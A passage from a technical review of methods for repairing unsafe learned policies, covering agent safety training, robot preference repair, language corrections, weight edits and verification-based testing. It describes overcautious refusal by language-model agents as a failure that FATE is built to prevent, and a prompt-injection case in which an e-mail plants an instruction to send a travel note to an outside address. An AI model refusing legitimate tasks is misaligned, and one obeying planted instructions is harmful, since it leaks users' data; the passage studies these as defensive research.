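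Repairs can improve safety simply by making a policy less useful, because a robot that does less has fewer chances to create hazards, such as leaving a stove on. Lu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff even without training. When they told vision-language models to identify hazards before planning, safety on IS-Bench improved by an average of 9.3%, but task success fell by 9.4%.

For language-model agents, the equivalent of doing nothing is refusing a request. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a method designed to prevent such refusals. In one example, a user asks an agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an e-mail into a travel note. The e-mail also contains a planted instruction to send the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to send it.

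A *verifier*, which for these tasks is a set of ordinary programs, scores the run from 0 to 1 on four objectives: security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusal, and valid use of tools. The agent then reads the task, its failed run and the verifier's feedback, and proposes eight corrected runs. The verifier executes each one from the original starting point and scores it.

FATE applies minimum scores before it compares the proposals. For a legitimate task with a planted instruction, a proposal needs at least 0.6 for usefulness, 0.7 for avoiding refusal, and 0.7 for valid tool use. An agent that refuses to handle the travel note might score 1.0 for security, but its usefulness would be close to zero, so its refusal can't become a training example.

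Of the remaining proposals, FATE discards any that another one matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. The survivors form the *Pareto front*. To choose among them, FATE uses a weighted score with a penalty for the worst shortfall:

$$R = \sum_m w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m\, w_m(1-z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ is that objective's weight, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A proposal that does very well on one objective and badly on another therefore loses to a balanced one.

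There is no separate minimum for security, so an insecure proposal could become a training example if no secure proposal passes the other three tests. The test for valid tool use will exclude some insecure proposals.

The agent first imitates the chosen repairs. It then writes eight new attempts for each failure and learns to favour those that score above the group's average, so this stage compares attempts within a group instead of in pairs. Yin and colleagues ran the whole process twice. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on test tasks not used in training.

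| Version | Followed the planted instruction | Completed the user's task under attack | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Tool filter, no training | 55.2% | 31.2% | not tested |
| Repairs without verifier scores | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
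| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

The guard against needless refusals seems to work. With the full method, these refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, and success on ordinary tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%. Choosing repairs for security alone made the agent almost as resistant to planted instructions as the full method did, but left its task completion rate about 11 percentage points lower.

FATE reduced the rate of successful attacks from 81.2% in the untrained agent to 54.0%, so the trained agent still followed more than half of the planted instructions. Yin and colleagues present this 33.5% relative reduction as a comparison with strong alternatives, but the baseline is the untrained agent. A filter on the agent's tools reached 55.2% without any training, and FATE's main advantage over it was in completing tasks.

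Engineers also still have to trade off safety against usefulness. Raising the minimum scores reduced successful attacks to 51.8% but cut task completion to 33.4%, and lowering them had the opposite effect.

The agent learned more from its own repairs than from a stronger model's, which supports having the policy produce the safe action, as SafeBranch does. But FATE's training prompts still contain the failed run and the verifier's comments, which the agent won't have when it meets a new task. Removing such feedback from the prompts helped SafeBranch, though Yin and colleagues didn't test whether it would help FATE.

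### Preference training for control policies

SafeBranch and FATE repair policies that are themselves language models. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) showed how to train policies for sequential decisions directly on preferences, without reinforcement learning. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to make existing control policies safer. Its 12 simulated tasks include controlling walking robots, cars and a drone.

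In PREFINE, a program rather than a language model sorts the recorded trajectories into safe and unsafe. The trajectories come with a numerical cost for unsafe behaviour, and the program compares each one's total cost with a limit. For each task, Verma and colleagues used 100 safe trajectories with high reward and 20 unsafe ones. They argue that people find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to score each one, but they didn't collect any human judgements. A language model could do the sorting where no cost is available, though they didn't test this.

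The policies under repair learned by imitating high-reward trajectories, safe or not. Those trajectories came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the policies under repair were not trained that way themselves.

PREFINE pairs each action in a recorded trajectory with an action sampled from the current policy in the same state. It labels the recorded action as better if the trajectory is safe, and the sampled action as better if the trajectory is unsafe. It then applies the DPO loss, with an extra term that rewards imitating the safe recorded actions.

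Verma and colleagues call the sampled actions counterfactual trajectories, but they keep the recorded states unchanged. The method assumes which action is safer without running the alternatives to see where they lead. That assumption is often wrong. By the researchers' measure, 54% of comparisons for a two-legged walker had contradictory safety labels early in training, and 38% still did later. For a running robot, the share fell only from about 70% to 62%.

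Verma and colleagues report that, despite this noise, the repairs reduced violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92%. The next table shows results for four of the 12 tasks. Both measures are on standard scales, and a cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Task | Original reward | Original cost | Reward after PREFINE | Cost after PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (AntVelocity) | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
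| Two-legged robot (Walker2dVelocity) | 0.93 | 9.81 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Rolling ball (BallRun) | 0.95 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Car on a circular course (CarCircle) | 0.97 | 4.58 | 0.54 | 1.23 |

PREFINE brought the cost below the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks, failing only with the car on the circular course. The claim that it retains expert-level performance is less convincing, because average reward across the 12 tasks fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65. The rolling ball lost more than half its reward, though the four-legged robot lost none.

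Unlike in SafeBranch, imitating the safe trajectories wasn't enough on its own. A policy trained only that way had a cost of 4.23 on the four-legged robot's task, far above the limit. The imitation term was still necessary, because without it the policy became too cautious and its return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

Verma and colleagues tuned the weight of the imitation term by trial and then kept it fixed for each family of tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) instead makes safety a constraint and adjusts the constraint's weight throughout training. People may prefer an unsafe stretch of behaviour because it completes the task, so the method collects preferences and safety labels separately. A language model that supplies the labels would also need to be asked about each separately, because if asked only which of two runs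 is better, its answer may reflect speed or success instead of safety.

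## Correcting a fixed robot policy with written instructions

Preference training changes a policy's weights, and engineers may have to repeat it for every new fault. A vision-language-action model seems to offer a shortcut because it takes a written instruction as input. A critic could describe the fault in a sentence and add the advice to the instruction without changing the weights. An engineer could read the advice before the robot used it, and delete it to undo the repair.

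In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a vision-language model writes a plan of instructions for a robot policy and infers from the observed result what the policy can do. It uses these conclusions to write a better plan for the next attempt, without changing the policy.

Most such policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* points out that these demonstrations are mostly successes and contain little about recovering from mistakes. Experiments on these policies are still relevant to repair based on diagnosis, because written advice can only help if the policy's actions depend on the words. Whether they do depends on which instructions were included in training, and this would also be true of a policy trained on rewards.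 The studies below measure task success, not safety.

### Retries, corrections and reversed corrections

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, distinguishes instructions about what to do, such as "Put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as advice to hold the carrot by its green end. Corrections are usually about how to do the task.

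The researchers ran five public models on four simulated tabletop tasks and collected 684 failed runs. For each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the critic, received a video and a simulator timeline that included the gripper's height and its distance from the object. It diagnosed the error and wrote one or two sentences of advice, such as moving the gripper further right to line up with a spoon's handle before closing.

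The researchers manually checked 50 corrections and judged that 44 identified the actual cause of the failure and that a robot could carry out all 50. This diagnostic accuracy is much better than general vision-language models have achieved when locating failures from video alone, probably partly because of the timeline.

The researchers then repeated each failed run from the same starting position in three ways:

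- A *retry* kept the original instruction and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the policy's random choices.
- A *correction* added the critic's advice to the instruction and kept the original seed.
- A *reversed correction* also kept the seed, but swapped every direction, object part and timing in the advice, so that "right" became "left" and "before closing" became "after opening".

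The reversed correction tests whether the content of the diagnosis matters, as the shuffled reports do in Zhu and Chang's hotel study. The table gives the share of failed runs that succeeded when repeated.

| Models | Failed runs | Retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models built to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

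A plain retry worked best for all five models. Its advantage over the correction was statistically significant for the three general models but not for the other two. No model did significantly better with the correction than with the reversed correction, and one recovered more failures with the reversed version (18.3%) than with the real one (13.0%).

A sound diagnosis can therefore fail to repair a policy's behavior because the policy can't use it. The experiment also shows why tests of corrections need a control in which the policy retries without advice. Otherwise, an engineer might credit the advice for rescuing 50 of the general models' 390 failed runs, although retrying alone would have rescued more than twice as many.

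### Whether the comparison was fair

Retries used a new seed while corrections kept the original one, which could have put corrections at a disadvantage. A policy that ignored the added sentence would probably repeat its original failure, but a retry could succeed by chance. In an appendix, the researchers reran the corrections with the retry's seed. Across the five models, retries recovered 20.9% of failures, corrections 10.8% and reversed corrections 10.5%. Corrections had recovered 10.2% with the original seed, so the seed doesn't explain the gap between retries and corrections.

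Timing doesn't seem to explain why corrections did worse than retries either. The robot received the advice before it started, even when the advice concerned a later moment. But in nearly half the failures, the critical part began at the first step, and corrections did worse in those cases too.

The researchers also tested adding a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. With the original seed, this recovered 19.7% of failures, almost as many as a retry. They conclude that the corrections reduced recovery because of their content, not because they added text. That fits the results for the public models, but not those for five comparison models that the researchers trained on the usual instructions. For those models, the neutral sentence recovered only 6.3% of failures, about the same as a correction (5.9%) and about half as many as a retry (13.1%). Some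 policies may therefore do worse when given any unfamiliar sentence.

Advice during the run didn't help either. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked on the robot every eight steps. When it gave advice only after noticing a failure, success fell by 1.2 percentage points for the general models and 1.3 for those built to follow instructions, but these drops could easily be chance. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell by 12.9 and 17.0 points. The manual check didn't cover Qwen3-VL-8B's advice, so bad advice may account for part of the loss.

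A robot can also retry partway through a run without any diagnosis in words. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, a small network uses the policy's internal activity to estimate whether the run will fail. If failure looks likely, a program moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged policy try again. On a set of long tasks, this cut the failures of three policies by 19% to 48%. Doubling the time limit without backtracking raised their success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. A written correction should also have to beat this kind of retry.

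### Why the advice had so little effect

The KAIST researchers blame the training data. In a typical robot dataset, each demonstration comes with one instruction, which stays the same while the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. A policy can learn to choose its movements from the changing images and use the instruction only to identify the task, and it may not need the instruction even for that. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions, because the scene usually made the task clear.

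The KAIST researchers measured *attention*, the weight a network gives to each part of its input, and found that the policies weren't simply ignoring the corrections. Per word or word piece, corrections received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the model. Even the models near the top of that range didn't clearly benefit from the corrections' content.

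To test their explanation, the researchers kept the recorded demonstrations and changed only the text. GPT-5.4 mini wrote about 273,000 instructions describing the robot's movement in each segment of a demonstration, such as lowering the gripper over a spoon and closing it. They trained the five kinds of model on these more detailed instructions, and the comparison models in the same way on the usual instructions.

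| Result | Usual instructions | Richer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions followed the stated direction | 53% | 84% |
| Failures recovered by a retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by a correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures recovered by a reversed correction | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Change in success with a new instruction at every check | −13.1 points | −2.0 points |

The first row compares the robot's path under a correction with its path under the reversed correction. A policy that ignored the words would score about 50%, so the usual training taught the models almost nothing about directions. The richer instructions made the models respond to directions and removed most of the harm from constant advice. But corrections still recovered slightly fewer failures than retries did, and reversed corrections recovered nearly as many as the original corrections. Moving in the requested direction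 often isn't enough to complete the task.

The researchers then built tasks in which only the instruction contained the necessary information. In one, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. This task is the closest thing in the study to a safety rule. The models trained on richer instructions picked up the carrot and put it on the plate in 25 of 120 runs, and in all 25 the gripper passed over the barrier instead of going around it.

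The models also did no better than chance when told which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. About 84% of the richer instructions mentioned a direction of movement, but only 0.004% identified part of an object by its colour. The models seem to have learned little beyond the kinds of advice in their training text.

Other developers have reached similar conclusions about the data. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes standard labels as too formulaic and imprecise, and reports training policies on a wider range of commands. The model in *π0.7* (2026) was trained on detailed descriptions of segments from many tasks, and a person can coach it step by step through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The KAIST results come from one type of arm and short tasks, so they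 don't rule out better results from policies like these.

### Advice in words the policy already knows

Instructions can work when they ask for something the policy has learned under similar wording. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 500 moments when two robot policies had stalled during long kitchen tasks. They restored the simulator to each moment and let the policy continue with different instructions. When they replaced the instruction for the overall task with one for the correct next step, such as turning on a particular burner, the policy completed the next part of the task 4.6 times as often. This was a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%.

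The content of the instructions mattered here. In a subset of these cases, rephrasing the original task made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step made the policy less likely to finish. A vision-language model given only the camera images achieved 91% of the gain from always naming the correct step.

However, when that model coached the policy for whole runs, success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, because the advice also disrupted runs that would have gone well. Tao and colleagues got better results by keeping only the successful coached runs, putting the original instruction back in the records, and training the policy on the edited records. The policy then succeeded in 56.8% of runs without any advice, compared with 51.9% after the same amount of training on successes it had achieved alone. SafeBranch also deletes its critic's advice from the training prompts so that the policy learns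 to work without it.

Another approach is to test which wordings a policy responds to. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) tried many sequences of instructions in a simulator and trained a small model to produce the ones that worked. They also trained it to predict when changing the instruction would help. At first, the model still intervened in 38.9% of the cases where intervening did harm. Requiring a higher predicted benefit before it intervened, with the threshold based on a separate set of runs, cut this to 9.3%. Overall success was 76.0%, compared with 70.9% when the model always intervened. The limit on harm holds only if new situations resemble those in the separate runs.

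### What one sentence from a person can fix

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turn the advice directly into movement, so that the correction does not depend on the policy's limited ability to interpret language. They first sorted the failures of two models on 90 simulated tasks. One person labelled every instruction that a model had failed at least once, giving 133 instruction-model pairs.

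| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Gave up after the first part of the task | 5% | 7% |

Kwon and colleagues argue that a small adjustment to the movement can fix only errors of distance or force. To correct such an error, a person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds that movement to the policy's actions. The policy then continues without correction. The same sentence is used for every run of the task.

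On tasks like those the policy was trained on, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures. On unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328, though most of those failures were of other types and the researchers wrote corrections for only four instructions. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the corrections with plain retries, so given the KAIST results, chance could explain some of these recoveries.

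The tests on a real arm are more convincing, because the correction applied to every trial, not just the failed ones. After the researchers moved its base, the arm picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials in each of two set-ups. With one corrective sentence for each group of trials that had failures, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The arm failed every trial of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, as expected from the classification.

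A correction can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs, and the correction rescues a share $\rho$ of the failures but ruins a share $\beta$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\rho - (1-p)\beta.$$

Kwon and colleagues applied the same correction to all 50 simulated runs of putting a mug in a microwave. It turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes and 8 of the 41 successes into failures, a net loss of three successes. The correction would have been useful only if something had first detected which runs were going wrong.

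GPT-5 mini also wrote corrections itself from the videos. These recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts each, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't estimate the size and timing of the error. The model was small and the prompt simple, so the result is weak evidence of how the best current critics would perform.

### Writing a clearer instruction into the weights

If a clearer instruction works, an engineer can copy its effect into the network. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) describes a robot that had to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". The policy, a version of π0.5 that hadn't trained on this task, usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl.

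To find the cause, they replayed 21 of these decisions with the same images and random noise, changing only the wording of the instruction. Renaming the cube made no difference. Putting "in the bowl" directly after the mention of the cube prevented the release in all but one to three cases. The policy had apparently connected the bowl only with the banana. It did much better when told to put the cube in the bowl and then put the banana in the bowl.

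Claude Opus built an edit that makes the network process the original sentence as it processes the clearer one. For a given layer, each row of a matrix $K$ holds the layer's typical input at one position in the image or text under the original instruction. The matching row of $V$ holds the difference that the clearer instruction makes to what the layer adds there. The change to the layer's weights is

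$$\Delta W = K^\top\left(KK^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}V,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the change from becoming too large. Multiplying $K$ by $\Delta W$ gives approximately $V$, so the original instruction now produces roughly the effect of the clearer one. This takes one calculation per layer, with no further training.

The effect on other inputs is easiest to see with a single row $k$ and its difference $v$. An input $x$ then gains the extra output

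$$x\,\Delta W = \frac{x\cdot k}{k\cdot k+\lambda}\,v.$$

Inputs close to $k$ receive nearly all of $v$, and unrelated inputs receive none. But the actual edit uses positions that occur in every task, such as parts of the camera image, so it could easily affect other tasks.

Abbas and Seraj therefore ran retention tests on 15 other tasks. The table shows the target task and six of the others.

| Task | Successes before the edit | Successes after the edit |
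|---|---|---|
| Cube then banana into the bowl (target) | 27 of 128 | 106 of 128 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | 22 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Put a cube left of the bowl | 8 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Put a cube right of the bowl | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Stack three cubes | 14 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Put a cube in the bowl | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Put a butter box on a raisin box | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

On the target task, the edit fixed 81 runs and broke 2. An edit of the same size in random directions did not improve performance. The eyeglasses and left-of-bowl tasks improved significantly, though nobody had predicted that, and the other 13 tasks did not change significantly.

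Those 13 tests were small, and the policy's results vary a lot. When Abbas and Seraj reran the unedited policy on the butter task with the same seeds, its score fell from 14 to 8. They estimate that a test with 32 pairs of runs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. The edit could have lowered scores on several tasks by 10 or 15 points without anyone noticing.

The edit is unnecessary if the instruction can be changed. In 64 of the test runs, the unedited policy succeeded 57 times with the clearer wording, while the edited policy succeeded 50 times with the original wording. The edit is useful when users will keep using wording that the robot misreads.

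Abbas and Seraj also gave seven other sessions of Claude Opus one faulty task each, without telling them about this method. The session given the cube-and-banana task traced the fault to the wording and wrote a different edit, which raised successes from 11 to 27 out of 64. Two others submitted edits that had no significant benefit, and four returned the policy unchanged.

One of those four later had more time to work on a robot that kept closing its empty gripper above a stack of two cubes. Its new edit cut these mistakes from 73 to 5 in the practice runs. But the robot still couldn't place the third cube reliably, so success on held-out runs rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, which was not a significant increase.

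Abbas and Seraj recommend editing a policy's weights if some input already makes the policy act correctly, and training the policy if none does. To repair a safety violation by editing the weights, an engineer would first have to find an instruction that makes the policy avoid the violation.

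## Testing a repaired policy before it is used

Retention tests as small as those of Abbas and Seraj can miss a sizeable loss of performance. An engineer who wants to use a repaired policy needs stronger evidence, showing how often the policy still breaks the safety requirement and whether the repair has caused new failures.

### What each kind of check can establish

With a complete model of the environment, a model checker can calculate the exact probability of a violation, as Gross and Spieker did with Storm after the overrides. *Reachability analysis* suits continuous quantities such as speed and distance, whose possible values cannot all be listed. It starts with a region that covers all possible starting states, computes a region that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this for the following steps. If none of these regions includes an unsafe state,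 no run can reach one within those steps. If a region does include one, the policy may be unsafe, or the region may be so loose that it includes unsafe states the system cannot reach.

| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | The probability of a violation | The model's states and probabilities match reality, and the states are few enough to list |
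| Reachability analysis | No run from a given starting region reaches an unsafe state | The equations cover everything the real system can do |
| Simulation on held-out episodes | An upper limit on the violation rate, at a stated confidence | The runs are independent, resemble real use and played no part in the repair |
| Human review of explanations | The diagnosis makes sense to an expert | The reviewer can tell a true explanation from a plausible one |

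Human review is the weakest evidence of safety, but a reviewer may notice something the other checks can't, such as an unwritten requirement.

### How much clean runs prove

If a policy commits a violation in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

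| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A policy that completes 300 test runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate of 1%, so a robot that does 100 jobs a day might cause one violation a day on average. König and colleagues' CartPole policy failed from 12 in 100 million starting states. An engineer would need about 25 million random runs of that policy to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

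One violation in n test runs raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineer then repairs the policy again, the count of test runs must restart, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

The bound also depends on how the engineer runs the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, in which case 300 trials provide less information than 300 independent ones. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, and only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. An engineer who stops as soon as the results look good will overestimate the policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential method for comparing robot policies that lets researchers check results as they arrive and still control the error rate.

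### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

A language model can write dozens of candidate repairs, and an engineer will naturally pick the one with the best test results. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true violation rate of 10%, and each gets 50 test runs. A typical candidate will have five violations, but the one with the fewest will have only 1.5 on average, a measured rate of 3%, even though it's no safer than the others.

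*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. If each selection uses fresh test runs, the best-measured of $K$ candidates overstates its true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The candidates in the example have no real differences, so $h^2$ is 0. With $\sigma$ at 4.2 percentage points and $\kappa_{20}$ at 1.87, the formula gives 7.9 points, close to the exact figure of 7.

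Accepting only revisions that seem to help can make the bias worse. Suppose a revision lowers a policy's true score by $e$, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of $e$. The revision will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and the apparent gain will then average about half of $e$. A method such as R2PO, which keeps whichever policy scored higher over 20 runs, will therefore sometimes accept a harmful revision and record it as an improvement.

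The remedy is to test the chosen candidate again on runs that were not used to choose it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem when analysts use the same historical data to choose and evaluate a policy. AeroRSI applies this remedy on a small scale by giving promising actions a second flight.

### Comparing the old and new policies from the same starts

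The fresh runs are more informative if the original and repaired policies start from the same states and face the same random events. The comparison then depends on the starts where only one policy causes a violation, since the rest show no difference between the two. If the repair had no effect, either policy would be equally likely to cause the violation in each of these starts.

Suppose an engineer runs the old policy and two repaired versions from the same 500 starts:

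| | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with the old policy | 40 | 40 |
| Violations with the repaired policy | 25 | 25 |
| Old violations removed | 20 | 38 |
| New violations caused | 5 | 23 |
| Chance of such an uneven split if the repair made no difference | 0.4% | 7% |

The totals are identical, but repair B has mostly replaced one set of failures with another. The two violation rates alone don't show this.

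*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) adjusts such a comparison for many candidates. It bounds the share of gains and the share of losses separately, and allows each bound a smaller chance of error as the number of candidates grows. With 25 candidates and 3,000 shared scenarios, a candidate that never did worse than the reference in testing could still do worse in up to 0.23% of scenarios. The simple rule gives a limit of 0.1% for a single clean test of that size.

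### Failures that a repair causes or exposes

Training a policy on its failures can make it perform worse elsewhere. He, Tian and colleagues showed this effect in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), using a small classification problem and two training sets of equal size. The first set covered ten ordinary regions and repeated a single critical one, while the second covered ten critical regions and repeated a single ordinary one. The second set raised accuracy on unfamiliar critical regions from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%.

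He and colleagues keep a frozen copy of their robots' old policy and switch to the new one only when a risk score is high. The robots still behave as they did before whenever the score is low, so an engineer has to test the switch as well as the new policy.

An engineer should also test behaviour that the repair wasn't meant to change. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), coding agents repaired programs that had failed after a change in their environment. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the repaired programs did about as well under other changes as they had before the repair (48% of days correct, compared with 47%). Repairs by open models often harmed the programs' original behaviour, though repairs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rarely did.

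The language model that makes the repair shouldn't control the test. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which an agent repairs software used to develop recommendation models. The agent doesn't control the acceptance rules or the test cases, and the cases include both the target failure and runs that already worked. After deployment, the system watches for the same failure and can reopen the investigation.

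### Searching for faults again after each repair

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues at Saarland University and KU Leuven repeat the search after every repair. They don't use a language model. They define a *fault* as a decision that could take the agent from a state where it can still guarantee safety to one where it can't. For example, a driver may stop correctly at 17 red lights before committing a single fault by deciding to drive too fast.

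The method searches for runs that end in a violation, locates the faults in them, repairs the policy, and searches again. When it finds no new faults, a verifier looks for any remaining unsafe run. If the verifier finds one, the cycle continues.

Each policy is a set of decision trees. Each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the available action with the highest total. The repair makes the smallest total change to the trees' stored scores that stops the policy choosing the faulty action in each listed state. If no such change exists, the method adds a tree that separates the conflicting states. Cascioli and colleagues prove that this always removes the listed faults. They also prove that the whole cycle produces a safe policy if one exists, the state space is finite, and time and memory are unlimited.

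They compared this with a penalty that applies only in the exact listed states, so it is similar to an override. The table shows four of the test problems. "Unsafe starts" are starting states from which the policy could reach a violation.

| Problem | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after repair | Unsafe starts with the penalty | Runs reaching the goal, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
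| Truck, one-way line | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% → 98.8% |
| Truck, two-way line | 80.9% | 0.3% | 80.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Truck, two-way icy line | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% → 13.8% |
| Stacking eight blocks | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% → 37.3% |

On the two-way line, penalties for 14,185 faults made no difference when the policy started from new states. Changing the stored scores worked much better because similar states share them. Language-model overrides, like the penalties, apply only in listed states, so there is a serious risk that they will also fail from new starting states.

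The last column shows why task success should be measured as well as safety. The repair made the block-stacking policy repeat the same moves in a cycle, which cut its successes by more than half. On the two-way line, the repaired policy was safe in nearly all cases but never reached the goal, and neither had the original policy.

Testing has to continue even after the ordinary search finds no more faults. On the icy line, the policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of starts at that point. The verifier then found another unsafe run, and further repairs brought the figure to zero. Removing an early failure can also let a run continue into states that the old policy never reached.

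Six of the final policies passed verification. For many others, the verifier ran out of time or memory. The original policies were trained to imitate neural networks, so the study repaired copies rather than the networks themselves.

### ReachECO: turning a failed proof into a local patch

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses reachability analysis both to find the fault and to repair it. The method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. Reinforcement learning can train such a controller, but the finished version is a digital logic circuit, so an engineer can change the action in one cell without changing the action in any other.

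ReachECO involves no language model. It works as follows:

1. Starting from boxes that cover all the starting states, it computes where the system could be at each step, including the moments between decisions.
2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, the program tries other actions there. For every box that could result, it must find a further safe action, and so on for as many steps as needed.
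3. If nothing works, the program goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. It also records states from which it has proved that a violation is unavoidable.
4. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, with a preference for small changes. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, the program goes further back.
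5. The analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes could have affected.

Step 3 lets the repair reach further back than Gross and Spieker's single step.

If $\pi_0$ is the original controller and $Q_r$ is the set of changed cells, the repaired controller is

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q\in Q_r} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q,$$

where $g_q(x)$ is 1 inside cell $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. Outside these cells, the repaired controller takes exactly the same actions as the original.

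Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- *Soundness*: if ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no run from the stated starting region reaches an unsafe state within the certified number of steps. If the computed regions stop growing, this holds forever. The proof assumes that the regions contain everything the real system could do.
- *Termination*: with finite numbers of cells, actions and steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair if there is one, ReachECO eventually stops. It may stop with the answer "unknown" instead of a repair.
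- *Completeness*: if ReachECO searches every action, and some controller with the same cells and actions would pass its analysis, it will find a repair. It can still miss a controller that is safe in reality but fails the analysis because the regions are too large.

Kresse and colleagues call an exhaustive search largely aspirational. Their experiments tried only a few actions, so the completeness result covers only repairs that use those actions.

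| Task | Controllers certified | Result before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car (ACC) | 5 of 5 | Average reward 2,434 | 8–13% | 2–19 seconds |
| Docking (Docking2D) | 3 of 3 | 100%, 100% and 76% of sampled runs safe | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15–65 minutes |
| Steering past two obstacles (Car2D) | 1 of 1 | All 1,000 sampled runs safe | 39 | 42 seconds |

In the car-following task, the average reward rose to 3,861 after the repair. Two methods that retrained the controller also passed verification, but they changed 97% and 48% of its actions. However, the average size of change was the same for the method that changed 48% and the best version of ReachECO. Both retraining methods also required the states that made a collision unavoidable to be specified in advance, while ReachECO can identify them automatically.

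The docking results show how narrow a certificate can be. One controller was certified without any changes, although 4.4% of its runs from a wider circle of starting points were unsafe. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only the smaller starting region.

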